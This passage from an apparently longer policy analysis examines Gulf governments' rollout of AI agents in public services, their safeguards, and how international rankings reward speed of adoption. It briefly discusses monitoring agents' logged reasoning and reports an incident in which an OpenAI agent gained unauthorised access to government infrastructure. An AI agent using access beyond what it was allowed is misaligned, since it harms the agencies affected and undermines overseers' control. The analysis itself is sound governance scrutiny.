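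The most ambitious safeguard is the Agent Control Tower, a monitoring system that every federal agent must connect to. Al Olama said it logs each agent's actions and "thoughts", presumably the reasoning the agent writes out as it works, and that both AI systems and people audit the agents. WAM's official account confirms the connection requirement and both kinds of audit but doesn't mention the logging. A common log would help an official who reopens a case see why an agent refused it, provided the agent recorded when it was guessing.

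Human auditors could look at only a small part of such a log. If agents handled half of the 308 million digital transactions recorded in 2025, auditors who checked one in a thousand would have 154,000 cases a year. At ten minutes each, that would take about 15 full-time staff, which any federal government can afford. But a random sample that small would have a 37 per cent chance of missing a fault that affected 1,000 people. AI auditors could read the whole log, but they may overlook the agents' mistakes if they use similar models. Complaints from the public would therefore remain an important way to find errors.

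Neither account explains whether the tower can halt an agent or reverse its actions. In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, McMullen calls the tower a serious step but argues that officials should be able to withdraw an agent's authority everywhere at once, and that auditors need a record they can verify without relying on the supplier. McMullen runs an identity company and has an interest in this advice, but it is sensible. McMullen cites an incident in June 2026 in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to infrastructure behind an Australian government statistics portal. The agency learned of it from OpenAI in September.

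FedAI mainly protects data and controls suppliers. It can host open models, which anyone may download and run, on infrastructure under the UAE's control, and its National AI Gateway gives government entities one secure point of access to approved products. WAM's Arabic-language *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى* presents this as an alternative to the unregulated use of online tools, a common problem because an employee who pastes a resident's file into a public chatbot may send it abroad. These controls do not test whether an agent applies the rules on residence permits correctly. Because entities can share agents through FedAI, a fault in one agent could spread to several ministries, though a correction could spread just as fast.

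The Cabinet also approved a new section on AI procurement in the federal government's financial policies. The section could become one of the strongest safeguards if it requires suppliers to hand over test results and lets auditors examine their systems. The November announcement gives only the section's subject, so readers cannot judge how strong the section is.

Training should help officials recognise when an agent is wrong. The government has signed up nine companies to provide it (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). Seven of them, including Microsoft, Oracle and the Emirati telecoms company Etisalat, are also among the 17 partners that supply FedAI. These companies know the products well, but they are less likely to teach officials when not to use them.

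### Inspection and appeal

The published material describes most of these safeguards but does not reproduce the rules. It states the purpose of the Control Tower, gives the headings of the August framework and confirms that the procurement section exists. An outsider would need the approval criteria, the test results and the agents' error rates to inspect the safeguards properly.

The announcements also give nobody outside the executive a right to see the Control Tower's logs. That right could go to the Federal National Council, a consultative assembly that already sends requests and recommendations to ministers. In July, ministers discussed the assembly's views on private-sector employment, health insurance, open data and other subjects, according to WAM's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026). The assembly could ask for regular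 reports on agents in the same way, even if it could not compel ministers to change anything.

Residents know more about how Mira will act on their instructions than about how to challenge a result. The official guide, as summarised in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026), says that users will be able to review their details and confirm a request, and that Mira will take no payment without their approval. These controls protect people from transactions they did not want, but don't help someone whose application an agency has refused. The summary describes no way to appeal a refusal or to reach an official who could reverse it. Residents may still be able to use existing complaint procedures and courts, but they need to know that an agent was involved before they can argue that it made a mistake.

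Existing government channels will stay open for services that Mira does not yet offer. This provides a useful fallback at first, but leaves open what happens to the older channels once every service has moved, which officials expect by the end of 2027. Mira may also come to act with less instruction. Mohammed bin Taliah, the chief of government services, said that it would apply for services "proactively" on people's behalf, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026). The guide, however, leaves the decision and approval with the user. These two accounts are consistent only if Mira prepares an application and then waits for the user's approval before submitting it.

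Gulf News quotes Al Olama as saying that an institution, not its AI agent, is responsible when a citizen is harmed. WAM attributes the same words to Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's digital minister, who sat on the same panel. The principle is a good one, but it may not be Emirati policy.

### The charge of recklessness

Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, called the plan "reckless" in the Taipei Times soon after the announcement. They object to judging ministries by how quickly they adopt AI, which they describe as a vendor's measure of success. They say a government owes people a duty of care that depends on human judgement.

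Ramos and Stojmenova Duh see three dangers. An agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Because each of its steps builds on the last, people may be unable to reconstruct what went wrong. And citizens may have to prove that a machine is mistaken, even though the state should have to justify its decision. People with little money, time or command of the language would find this hardest. They imagine a migrant worker who loses legal status because an agent cannot read an employer's documents.

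Their evidence comes from older systems, including Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In Arkansas and Idaho, algorithms replaced nurses in deciding how much home care disabled people received, and some people lost between 20 and 50 per cent of their care before courts intervened. These cases show that software far simpler than an AI agent can cause great harm when officials trust it and the people affected have no quick way to object. Because none of the systems was an agent, the cases can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong.

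That weakens the most common defence of the Emirati plan, which is that most early uses will be simple, high-volume tasks. Roushdy's prediction is plausible, and the first four agents fit it. Simple tasks are easier to test, and clear rules leave an agent less room to guess. But the simplicity of a task is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. Renewing a residence permit may involve only a few checks, yet a mistake in one of them could lead to someone losing their job.

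The government's stated principles address part of the criticism. Sheikh Mohammed said in April that people come first, and Al Gergawi said in June that agents make employees more capable and do not replace them. The Control Tower, which Al Olama described months after Ramos and Stojmenova Duh wrote, would make agents' decisions easier to reconstruct if its logs are complete. Leaving out 30 per cent of services would limit the damage from a repeated mistake. Even with both measures, residents would still have to prove that an agent was wrong unless the government gave reasons for each refusal and let a person with authority reconsider it.

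Industry advisers who broadly support the programme share some of these concerns. Aben Pagar of the consultancy Konexo praises the Gulf governments' ambition but says their rules for AI are often stronger on paper than in practice. In Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, Pagar says that each system needs a named owner and that people should be able to challenge decisions where necessary. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC recommends continuous audits for bias because the UAE's population is so varied in language and culture. Ranjan also considers redesigning policies and procedures the hardest part and expects it to take several years, which is difficult to reconcile with the programme's two-year deadline.

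Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also predict that other governments will feel pressure to follow, because the UAE presents itself as a model of digital government. Ranjan agrees about the Gulf. For the past decade, Ranjan said, governments there compared themselves by how many services they offered online, and the UAE is replacing that benchmark with readiness for agents. If they are right, the Emirati deadline could lead officials elsewhere to spend less time on testing, even if the UAE falls well short of 50 per cent.

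### Results by the end of November 2026

The government has so far announced many more plans than results.

| Commitment | Deadline | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in half of federal operations, services and procedures | April 2028 | Four agents launched in May; no share announced |
| One new agentic service or operation in each of 50 entities | About September 2026 | Projects still awaiting launch on 9 September |
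| Training for 80,000 employees | No separate date | Nine training companies signed up; no total announced |
| FedAI | No separate date | Ministries began connecting by October; Cabinet approval and 17 partners in November |
| Mira | First services in March 2027, all by the end of 2027 | Public demonstration in November |
| 50 per cent less time and 90 per cent better quality | No separate date | No baseline or result announced |

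The 90-day exercise is an early sign of how the government treats its own deadlines. It began in June, but on 9 September the ministerial council was still reviewing entities' submitted projects, which would launch "in the coming phase". The June instructions were ambiguous, since they required a launch within 90 days but ended with a phase for planning the implementation. Some entities may have launched on time without publicity. If most took longer, that is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that officials can miss a speed target when a system is not ready.

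Sultan Al Jaber, the industry minister, gave one of the few measured results at Mira's launch, where he said AI saves his department about 14,600 staff hours a year, roughly the working time of eight people. The figure covers AI in general, so agents may account for little of it. It also doesn't measure errors.

At the May retreat, Al Jaber presented a larger example from ADNOC, the state oil company, which he also runs. He said the company had more than 115 agents in its corporate services and that employees had built 3,000 more models for their daily work. Mistakes in a company's internal paperwork do much less harm than mistakes in a residence permit office, so ADNOC's experience is only a partial guide for ministries.

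The government could still collect better evidence before Mira opens in March 2027. It already has a satisfaction rate of 92 per cent for priority services in 2025. For each permit service, it could also publish how many applications officials refuse, how many refusals they later reverse and how long applicants wait. Once agents have taken over the work, it will be much harder to compare them fairly with the officials who did it before.

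## Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar: competition within the Gulf

In January 2025, fifteen months before the federal government set its target, Abu Dhabi announced that it would become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. Saudi Arabia scores its ministries on how ready they are to adopt new technology, while Qatar's most prominent recent move has been to finance AI infrastructure. These governments are neighbours with similar economies and ambitions, so if states race each other to adopt AI, there should be signs of it here.

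### Abu Dhabi's 2027 deadline

Abu Dhabi has committed AED 13 billion (about US$3.5 billion) over three years to adopting AI in government. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement runs the programme and set out its aims in *Abu Dhabi to be the world’s first fully AI-native government*. The programme would introduce more than 200 AI systems, move all government computing to a "sovereign" cloud under the state's control, and digitise and automate every process. The department expected it to add AED 24 billion to the economy and create 5,000 jobs.

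Officials disagree about how far automation should go. Faisal Al-Hawy, who heads the department's AI Factory, described the goal as a government that relies entirely on AI, according to Emirates 24/7's *Abu Dhabi aims to become the world's first fully AI-powered government*. In Gulf News's *AI Everything Abu Dhabi*, Wesam Lootah, the head of digital government, said that some processes suit heavy automation, while others work better when AI supports professionals. Lootah's approach is safer, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to automate everything.

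Residents mostly encounter the programme through TAMM, an app with five million users and more than 1,200 public and private services. One feature, AutoGov, handles licence renewals and medical appointments without waiting for a request. Another, GovIQ, is due to appear at Gitex, a technology exhibition that opens in Dubai on 7 December. It should identify services a person may qualify for and, with consent, fill in the forms and follow up the application. This could help people who do not know what they are entitled to. But people the system overlooks never receive a refusal, so they have no decision to appeal against.

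Abu Dhabi's public count of AI systems in use has barely changed. In September 2025 the Department of Government Enablement (2025) reported more than 100 uses across more than 40 government entities. Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi to take AI government ambitions to GITEX 2026* gives the same figures fourteen months later, with more than 200 further applications in the pipeline. The actual number may have grown, since both sources say only "more than 100". If it has not, Abu Dhabi would have to launch nearly two systems a week throughout 2027 to reach 200, which would leave little time to test each one.

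The training figures are also hard to reconcile. In 2025 the department said that over 95 per cent of the Abu Dhabi government's 30,000-plus employees had completed comprehensive AI training. In October 2026 officials announced a plan to train about 23,000 by early 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to train 23,000 government employees in AI by 2027* (2026). These are probably different courses, but neither figure measures how many employees can tell when an AI system is wrong.

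Evidence about the service itself is more encouraging. Customer satisfaction with TAMM rose from 78 per cent in 2022 to 94.5 per cent, and the app completes about 90 per cent of transactions within a day. The department's chairman, Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab, now wants to judge AI by the time it saves people (Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi to showcase more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026*). That is a better measure than the number of launches, but it would also count a quick, wrongful refusal as time saved. Mohamed Al Askar, who runs TAMM, warned in Khaleej Times' *Long queues, pile of papers* (2026) that adding AI to a bad process only makes it faster.

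### One officer for adoption and governance

Every Abu Dhabi government entity has a Chief Data and AI Officer. When the Department of Government Enablement announced these posts, it made each officer responsible for adoption, governance and innovation. Its January review of the year mentioned only adoption and innovation (Department of Government Enablement, 2026). Gulf News' November account includes governance again and adds ethics. The duties may not have changed, but adoption is the only one that every description includes.

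These duties conflict when a system is not ready. Suppose an entity plans to unveil a permit tool at Gitex, and a late test shows that the tool wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty. Postponing the launch would disappoint the officer's superiors, who are counting on it, but going ahead may have no consequences for the officer, because rejected applicants are unlikely to learn what went wrong. The "maker and checker" controls that Al Olama cited from banking suggest dividing the duties between two people.

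Combining the duties has good reasons behind it, however. The officer who introduces a system knows how it works, can have it repaired and cannot blame anyone else for its failure. A separate ethics office might hear about the system only after the entity had signed the contract. Specialists are also scarce, and if the duties were split, more than 40 entities would each need a second one.

Abu Dhabi could keep the officers and let someone outside the entity decide whether high-stakes systems may launch. Lootah says that officials assess each use for customer benefit, security, governance and operational readiness, and that people review the weightier decisions. If the Department of Government Enablement makes these assessments, the same conflict arises at a higher level, because the department is responsible for meeting the 2027 deadline.

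### How Saudi Arabia pushes its ministries

Two Saudi bodies shape how ministries use AI. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), founded in 2019, both regulates and promotes data and AI. The Digital Government Authority, founded in 2021, sets standards for online services and measures how well agencies meet them. Both encourage adoption, though neither has a published deadline like Abu Dhabi's.

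SDAIA's draft AI-First Policy would make AI the default consideration for public services and operations. Under such a policy, a ministry might have to justify not using AI, instead of having to justify using it as it might today. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), by an advisory firm unconnected with SDAIA, says that the draft also encourages human oversight and data protection. Public consultation closed on 28 July.

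In 2026, Saudi Arabia's Digital Government Authority assessed 54 agencies on their readiness to adopt emerging technologies, including AI and robotics, and published the names of the top 20. Four agencies reached the highest level, including the Ministry of Interior and the Ministry of Energy, according to Zawya's *Saudi government agencies continue advancing in emerging technologies adoption exceeding 76%*. The overall score, 76.04 per cent, is the simple average of scores for research, communication, proof and integration. The authority may consider safety within these categories but does not report a separate score for it.

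SDAIA's National AI Index places government bodies at one of six levels of AI maturity, and its first phase covered 30 bodies (OECD's *National Data and AI Strategy*). Scoring readiness is less dangerous than setting a quota for launches, because a ministry can improve its score by cleaning up its data or training its staff. Naming only the best agencies also rewards success without shaming the rest. Still, a minister who wants a place among those named has a reason to produce something visible before the next assessment.

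Saudi officials publicise savings and investment more than spending. SDAIA says Deem, the government cloud, merged 274 data centres and had a financial impact of more than SAR 6.7 billion (about US$1.8 billion), according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic-language *تقرير أممي يبرز تبنّي السعودية منظومة مؤسسية قوية للحكومة الرقمية*. The national strategy aims to attract about US$20 billion of investment in data and AI by 2030. Neither figure is a budget for AI in ministries, so they cannot be compared with Abu Dhabi's AED 13 billion.

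Saudi Arabia has no law specifically on AI, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Its ministries face a mixture of law, guidance and drafts.

| Saudi instrument | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law | Protection of personal data, including when government bodies sell data products | Binding |
| AI Ethics Principles | Named people in ethics roles | National framework, with SDAIA as supervisor and enforcer |
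| National AI Risk Management Framework | Identification, treatment and monitoring of risks | Non-binding |
| AI Cybersecurity Guidelines | Security controls from design to deployment | Non-binding draft; consultation closed in August 2026 |
| AI-First Policy | AI as the default consideration in public services | Draft; consultation closed in July 2026 |
| Responsible AI Policy | Risk tiers, and accredited tests before release of high-risk systems | Consultation in spring 2026 |

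Saudi Arabia's Responsible AI Policy could become the most important safeguard. Under the draft described in Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation*, SDAIA would ban systems that pose a critical risk. Nobody could release a high-risk system until SDAIA had accredited its safety reports and test results, and SDAIA could order the suspension of dangerous systems. A minister who wanted to launch a system would therefore no longer have the final decision. However, compliance would become mandatory first for large companies and entities in high-risk sectors, so the requirements might not apply to some ministries until later.

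SDAIA would have the same conflict of duties as Abu Dhabi's officers. One of its three agencies writes the rules, another runs national data infrastructure and the third promotes AI research and deployment. SDAIA's own Tawakkalna app has more than 36 million users. If SDAIA added a high-risk AI service to the app, it would have to accredit its own work.

Some Saudi systems already operate where mistakes could be serious. RASID, for example, analyses images of travellers' medicines at border checkpoints to detect controlled drugs. An inspector who trusts a false match could detain someone for carrying legally prescribed medicine. By contrast, an error in the Saudi Water Authority's tool for sorting posts on X would mostly mislead the authority's managers.

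### Why these governments want to lead

Dependence on oil explains much of the Gulf states' ambition in AI. Saudi Arabia wants new sources of income before demand for oil declines, and DGA Group says that the limits of the country's expensive construction projects have made digital industries more attractive. Alexander (2026) argues in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* that AI could also reduce the Gulf's dependence on low-skilled foreign labour. Gulf states would have these reasons to pursue AI even if they weren't competing with each other.

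Foreign investment is more competitive, because a company choosing a regional base may pick only one country. *Industry deep dive*, by Roland Berger, a consultancy that advises governments, says investors will judge national AI strategies by whether the government itself can deliver. It calls Saudi Arabia's decision to name 2026 the Year of AI a sign that the time for preparation is over. Consultancies stand to gain from that message, but a minister who believes it will be reluctant to announce another year of testing.

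Competition for American chips gives governments another reason to use AI themselves. The United States must approve exports of the most advanced chips. Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia both announced large data-centre projects with American partners in 2025, and Abu Dhabi's planned campus would have a capacity of five gigawatts. Ministries are customers for such infrastructure. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce, for instance, has adopted a cluster of Nvidia chips from HUMAIN, the kingdom's state-owned AI company.

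Qatar is competing over AI infrastructure without having set a prominent target for AI use in its own ministries. It planned a "knowledge-based" economy in 2008 and later set up an AI centre, which wrote a national strategy. In December 2025 its sovereign wealth fund launched Qai, a company that invests in AI infrastructure. These moves are evidence of competition to host and finance AI, but they are little evidence of how quickly Qatari ministries are adopting it.

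Centralised rule helps these states act on their ambitions. Alexander credits Gulf monarchies with rapid decisions and coordinated delivery, but warns that dependence on a few officials and royals can lead to wasted money or sudden reversals. Abu Dhabi also benefits from having a small government, with about 30,000 employees, and can retrain nearly all of them within a few years. Saudi Arabia is far larger, so small administrations cannot be the whole explanation. Kuwait has similar resources to its neighbours but had no national AI strategy until 2024, so wealth and nearby rivals are evidently not enough if leaders are interested in other things.

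### How much of this is rivalry?

The order in which the Gulf states acted is clearest in investment. Abu Dhabi created MGX, a national champion for AI investment, Saudi Arabia followed with HUMAIN in May 2025, and Qatar launched Qai seven months later. This sequence suggests competition or imitation, but Saudi Arabia and Qatar may instead have been solving the same problem as Abu Dhabi. AI was becoming too expensive for private companies to finance alone, so Abu Dhabi's G42 brought in a sovereign wealth fund to form MGX. Alexander describes the Gulf states only as "potentially competing".

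The timing of adoption policies is weaker evidence of competition. SDAIA published its AI-First draft about two months after the UAE announced its federal target, but a policy for a whole government usually takes longer than that to write. In March, a month before the UAE's announcement, the Saudi Cabinet had already named 2026 the Year of AI. A convincing case that Saudi Arabia was responding to the UAE would need an official who cited the UAE, or a Saudi deadline that moved after April.

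Gulf governments measure themselves against one another. In a study published in November 2026, SDAIA boasts that the Saudi supercomputer Shaheen 3 leads the Gulf states and that the kingdom is first in the region at developing leading models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic-language *السعودية تتقدم عالمياً بمعايير الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Both comparisons are about building AI, but Abu Dhabi also advertises something closer to adoption, TAMM's prize for the best comprehensive government app in the Gulf. These examples are good evidence that governments like to outdo their neighbours, but weaker evidence that they have shortened any tests to do so.

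Pressure between ministries may matter more from day to day than rivalry between Gulf states. DGA Group expects AI projects at the Saudi tourism and commerce ministries to push other ministries to follow. Ministers can see what their colleagues have launched, and they all answer to the same ruler. If pressure between ministries does matter more, an agreement between Gulf states to slow down would leave much of the pressure to adopt AI in place.

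Such an agreement is not close. The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), whose members are Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain, had no coordinated approach to AI when Alexander wrote in early 2026, although officials hold relevant talks through bodies such as its e-Government Committee. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute has proposed shared AI infrastructure and investment funds, and the six states have worked together before in aviation, shipping and petrochemicals. Shared tests for government AI would be cheaper than shared data centres, and would help most with the Arabic-language systems that every member needs.

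### The dispute over oversight

Defenders of the Gulf approach point to its dedicated AI authorities. Nasser Ali Khasawneh of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland told Computer Weekly that GCC countries were among the first to create central AI bodies with a clear remit. He expects governments to set clearer requirements for how controls work in practice. Centralised power also helps when something goes wrong, because one order can stop a faulty system in every ministry and a ruler can dismiss the minister responsible without waiting for an election.

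But the ruler has to find out about a failure first, and the officials who would report it are often the ones the government rewards for adopting AI. Elsewhere, leaders can also learn of failures through courts, journalists and legislators. In Saudi Arabia the king appoints all 150 members of the Consultative Assembly, which can advise the government but not overrule it. Qatar held its first legislative election in 2021, then abolished such elections after a referendum in 2024. Saudi residents can challenge government decisions in administrative courts, but proving that software made a mistake requires records that the agency holds. Journalists in all three places work under tight restrictions, which makes it harder to show that many people have suffered the same error.

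In the model of two governments that choose whether to rush or test, a government gains by rushing when the reward for being first, P, exceeds four times h, the share of harm that reaches the decision-makers. If h is 0.5, P must be above 2. If weak courts and a cautious press reduce h to 0.1, any P above 0.4 is enough. A modest reward, such as a good headline, could then be enough reason to skip a test. A vigilant ruler can raise h again, but only for failures that become known.

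The best evidence of a gap between policy and practice comes from SDAIA's own study, which found that 97 per cent of Saudi government bodies use or develop AI, while 77 per cent have practices for governing it and 63 per cent have committed to formal procedures for following SDAIA's national principles. At least a fifth of all government bodies therefore use or develop AI without governance practices, and at least a third do so without that commitment. Some may use it only to draft emails. But SDAIA has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap, and it deserves credit for publishing these numbers.

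Participants at a closed-door roundtable held by the research institute ORF Middle East called for legislation, named officials and independent certification before governments deploy AI agents on a large scale. They proposed starting with routine services whose mistakes are easy to reverse, and keeping people at the centre of decisions on immigration, welfare and security screening. The Saudi draft comes close to their proposal on certification, but SDAIA is not independent of the government or of the push for adoption.

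### Foreign suppliers and the 2026 war

Abu Dhabi's "sovereign" cloud keeps data under local control, but much of the technology is American. Microsoft is helping to build the cloud with G42, and the government is giving 35,000 employees access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. OpenAI and Microsoft also help train the staff. Local alternatives, including the Saudi language model ALLaM, still depend mainly on chips from Nvidia.

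Dependence on foreign suppliers creates a safety problem as well as a political one. When a supplier updates a model, a tool built on it may stop applying the rules correctly, so the agency must retest it on the supplier's schedule. The US government could also restrict chips or services during a dispute.

Abu Dhabi's government and OpenAI are jointly converting regulations into a form that AI systems can read, which involves OpenAI in how those systems will interpret the law. Each automated decision is meant to cite the rule behind it. This could make it much easier for applicants to challenge refusals, if they can see the citation. But someone must decide what an ambiguous rule means before the software applies it, and a mistake would affect every later case under that rule.

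The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed that the Gulf's data centres are also vulnerable to attack. Iran retaliated against US-operated data centres in the region, among many other targets. Alexander still expects the region to remain prominent in AI, and the governments have kept their plans. At its meeting on 10 March, the Saudi Cabinet condemned Iran's attacks and approved the Year of AI (Argaam's *Saudi Cabinet names 2026 ‘Year of AI’* (2026)). DGA Group says the conflict added to Saudi Arabia's fiscal pressures, which made the hoped-for returns from digital industries more attractive.

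Participants in the ORF Middle East discussion warned that keeping data within the country does not by itself make services resilient. Saudi Arabia's merger of 274 data centres saved money, but if the remaining sites lack adequate backups, one strike could now disrupt many agencies. Abu Dhabi says TAMM eliminates more than 36 million visits a year to government offices. During a long outage, people would need those offices again, along with staff who still knew how to process applications by hand.

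Keeping copies of essential records in a friendly country would reduce the danger. A Saudi draft law of April 2025 would have let foreign entities keep data in the kingdom under their own countries' laws, but the government has not enacted it. Gulf governments could seek the same terms abroad, although they would have to relax their preference for keeping sensitive data at home.

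## International rankings and claims to be first

The United Nations published its latest survey of digital government on 19 November 2026. A day later the UAE announced, in WAM's *UAE advances to fifth globally in UN E-Government Development Index* (2026), that it had climbed from 11th place to fifth. Saudi Arabia ranks its own ministries. Its digital government strategy also aims to "secure top rankings in international indicators", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads the digital government revolution*.

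A high rank rewards a government for moving first, and a minister can show it to investors and voters. If governments earn points mainly by launching services and publishing strategies, officials who want a higher rank have little reason to spend months on testing.

### What three rankings measure

The UN's E-Government Development Index covers 194 countries. It gives equal weight to online public services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital, which covers education and people's ability to use digital technology (Infobae's *Cuáles son los 10 países que tienen el mayor nivel de desarrollo*, 2026). South Korea leads the 2026 edition, followed by Denmark, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The survey, subtitled "From Digital Government to Agentic Government", discusses the risks of AI in public administration (Biometric Update's *Kazakhstan enters UN’s top digital government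 tier as AI raises the stakes*). But none of the index's three scores measures how often a government's AI makes mistakes or whether anyone corrects them.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. Its 2025 edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), scores 195 countries on how far their governments can use AI to benefit the public. It uses 69 indicators in six areas: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion of AI in the economy, and resilience. The United States, France and the United Kingdom are the top three.

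The six pillars do not seem to count equally. Denmark averages 80.0 across them and China 77.2, yet China ranks 8th and Denmark 11th. China outscores Denmark only on infrastructure and on development and diffusion, so these two pillars probably carry extra weight. China scores 49 for public sector adoption, well below Albania's 69. Iida and colleagues warn that outsiders can see little of what China deploys and that its overall rank probably understates its capabilities. The rank is a poor guide to how much AI Chinese ministries use.

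The third index, the World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* (2025), covers 197 economies and averages four components: core government systems, online services, citizen engagement, and "enablers" such as laws, strategies and skills. Within each component, newer and strategically important indicators count for more. Officials in 158 economies answered questions about their own governments, and World Bank staff then checked the answers. The Bank sorts economies into four groups, with 80 in the top one, and names no official leader because it does not consider the index a ranking.

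Only one of the Bank's 48 indicators mentions AI, and it measures whether a government has ethical guidelines for adopting AI. If all 16 indicators in the "enablers" component counted equally, this one would make up about 1.6 per cent of the total score. Its true share is probably smaller, because it belongs to one of the lower weight classes. About 45 per cent of economies already have such guidelines, and a government can earn the points without showing that any agency follows them.

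Oxford Insights gives safeguards more credit, through its governance and resilience pillars, but mostly for principles, structures and plans. Saudi Arabia scores 93.2 for governance, above Germany's 91.2, although several of Saudi Arabia's main AI policies are still drafts or non-binding. Oxford Insights deliberately accepts voluntary programmes as an alternative to law. This is fair to countries with different legal traditions, but a high score does not prove that an agency has tested the AI systems it uses to make decisions, such as whether to refuse a permit.

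The UAE also has a perfect score on the UN's e-participation index, tied for first place with 15 other countries. WAM says this reflects the public's role in developing policies and services through interactive platforms. But the UAE has no political parties, and its federal assembly can only advise. A government can evidently get a perfect score for giving people ways to express their views online, whether or not it acts on them.

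### Rising without making anything safer

The Philippines rose from 73rd to 54th in the UN index between 2024 and 2026. *PH climbs 19 spots in UN E-Government ranking* (2026), a release sponsored by the country's digital government programme, gives the component scores. The index is a simple average of three components, so an improvement in one raises the index by a third as much.

| Component | 2024 | 2026 | Contribution to the overall gain |
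|---|---|---|---|
| Online services | 0.8054 | 0.9035 | 0.033 |
| Human capital | 0.7256 | 0.7860 | 0.020 |
| Telecommunications | 0.7554 | 0.7827 | 0.009 |
| Overall score | 0.7621 | 0.8241 | 0.062 |

More than half of the gain came from online services. Filipinos may well be better off, since an online form saves them a journey. But suppose the government now replaced that form with an AI agent that wrongly refused one applicant in fifty, and assessors raised the online services score by another 0.03 because the new service did more. The country's overall score would rise by 0.01, the same as if the agent made no mistakes.

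Tiny differences decide the order at the top of the table. Singapore's published component scores average 0.97217 and Saudi Arabia's average 0.97210. A human capital score less than a thousandth of a point higher would have put Saudi Arabia third and Singapore fourth.

A country's rank can also change because the ranking contained errors. Oxford Insights first published its 2025 index in December with incorrect scores. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported that the Philippines had climbed to 49th and that China was sixth. In the corrected version of January 2026, the Philippines is 43rd and China eighth. The correction raised the Philippines by six places, almost as many as the seven it was reported to have gained.

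Publishing a strategy can also improve a country's ranking. Egypt released the second edition of its national AI strategy in early 2025 and then scored 100 out of 100 for policy capacity, a pillar that rewards a clear national vision and the resources to pursue it. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reported that the country rose 14 places. Oxford Insights changed its question and its method that year, so the strategy may explain only part of the rise. Official documents are limited evidence of progress, according to the UN survey. It describes Pakistan's new digital law as a foundation for the country's progress but notes that passing a law does not show that it has had an effect yet (Arab News' *Pakistan jumps 17 places in UN digital public service delivery rankings*).

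### Choosing the flattering number

Governments can choose from many rankings of AI readiness, which often disagree. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared five major indexes of countries' AI or digital readiness and found an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Adding two newer indexes, one on AI governance and one on responsible AI, reduced the average to 0.33. Some pairs agree closely, such as the Oxford index and the International Monetary Fund's, at 0.93. But responsible AI scores correlate negatively with Stanford University's measure of AI "vibrancy", so countries that do well at research and industry are, if anything, less likely to score well on rights.

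Governments can claim to be first by choosing a favorable index, or one part of an index. Azerbaijan ranked 38th overall in the UN's 2026 index but first in the world for "institutional framework", according to 1news.az's *Azerbaijan enters world's top 11 for online public services*. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* reports the result of a survey by the research company Public First, which covered about 300 public employees in each of ten countries. The survey can show how those employees feel about AI at work, but "globally" overstates its coverage.

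The World Bank's *Global Program on GovTech & Public Sector Innovation* states that the bank's GovTech index is not meant to evaluate an economy's readiness or performance. Yet Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 2nd globally in digital government* (2025) reported that the kingdom scored 99.64 per cent and placed second worldwide, and a later Arab News article on the same index put it first.

The rankings also share data. The World Bank's index includes all three components of the UN index, and UCLA's *Data Critique* lists data from both among the sources for the 2024 Oxford index. A government that improves one UN score may therefore rise in several rankings and present this as independent confirmation of its progress.

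Levy Yeyati argues that all this leads governments to "invest for the index". Saudi Arabia's data and AI strategy aimed to reach the top 15 countries in AI, and several Latin American governments published strategies, often in English, with almost no money to carry them out. These examples suggest that rankings caused the policies, but they don't establish it. The evidence is much better for an older ranking, of business regulation.

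### Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized company, for instance to register property or pay taxes. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* describes how the index grew from five indicators in 133 countries in the 2004 edition to twelve indicators in 190 countries. Ten of the twelve counted toward the overall ranking. Other well-known indexes of competitiveness and economic freedom used Doing Business data.

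In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) examined whether the index changed countries' regulations, which the Bank had no mandate to set. They measured how far the index dominated other business-climate indexes, then used media coverage and regulatory data to show that governments changed their rules in response to it. Because such data cannot fully rule out that these governments would have reformed anyway, the researchers also tested how the pressure works. In a survey experiment, the ranking shaped how professional investors saw a country's investment opportunities. This suggests that ministers who care about rank because investors might notice it are being realistic.

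They also studied India, where several agencies worked together to raise the country's position. Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted India in the top 50, and it rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Many of the reforms from such campaigns are useful, since slow company registration benefits few people. But officials concentrate on the procedures an index covers, and this one measured how much rules burdened companies much better than how well they protected anyone else.

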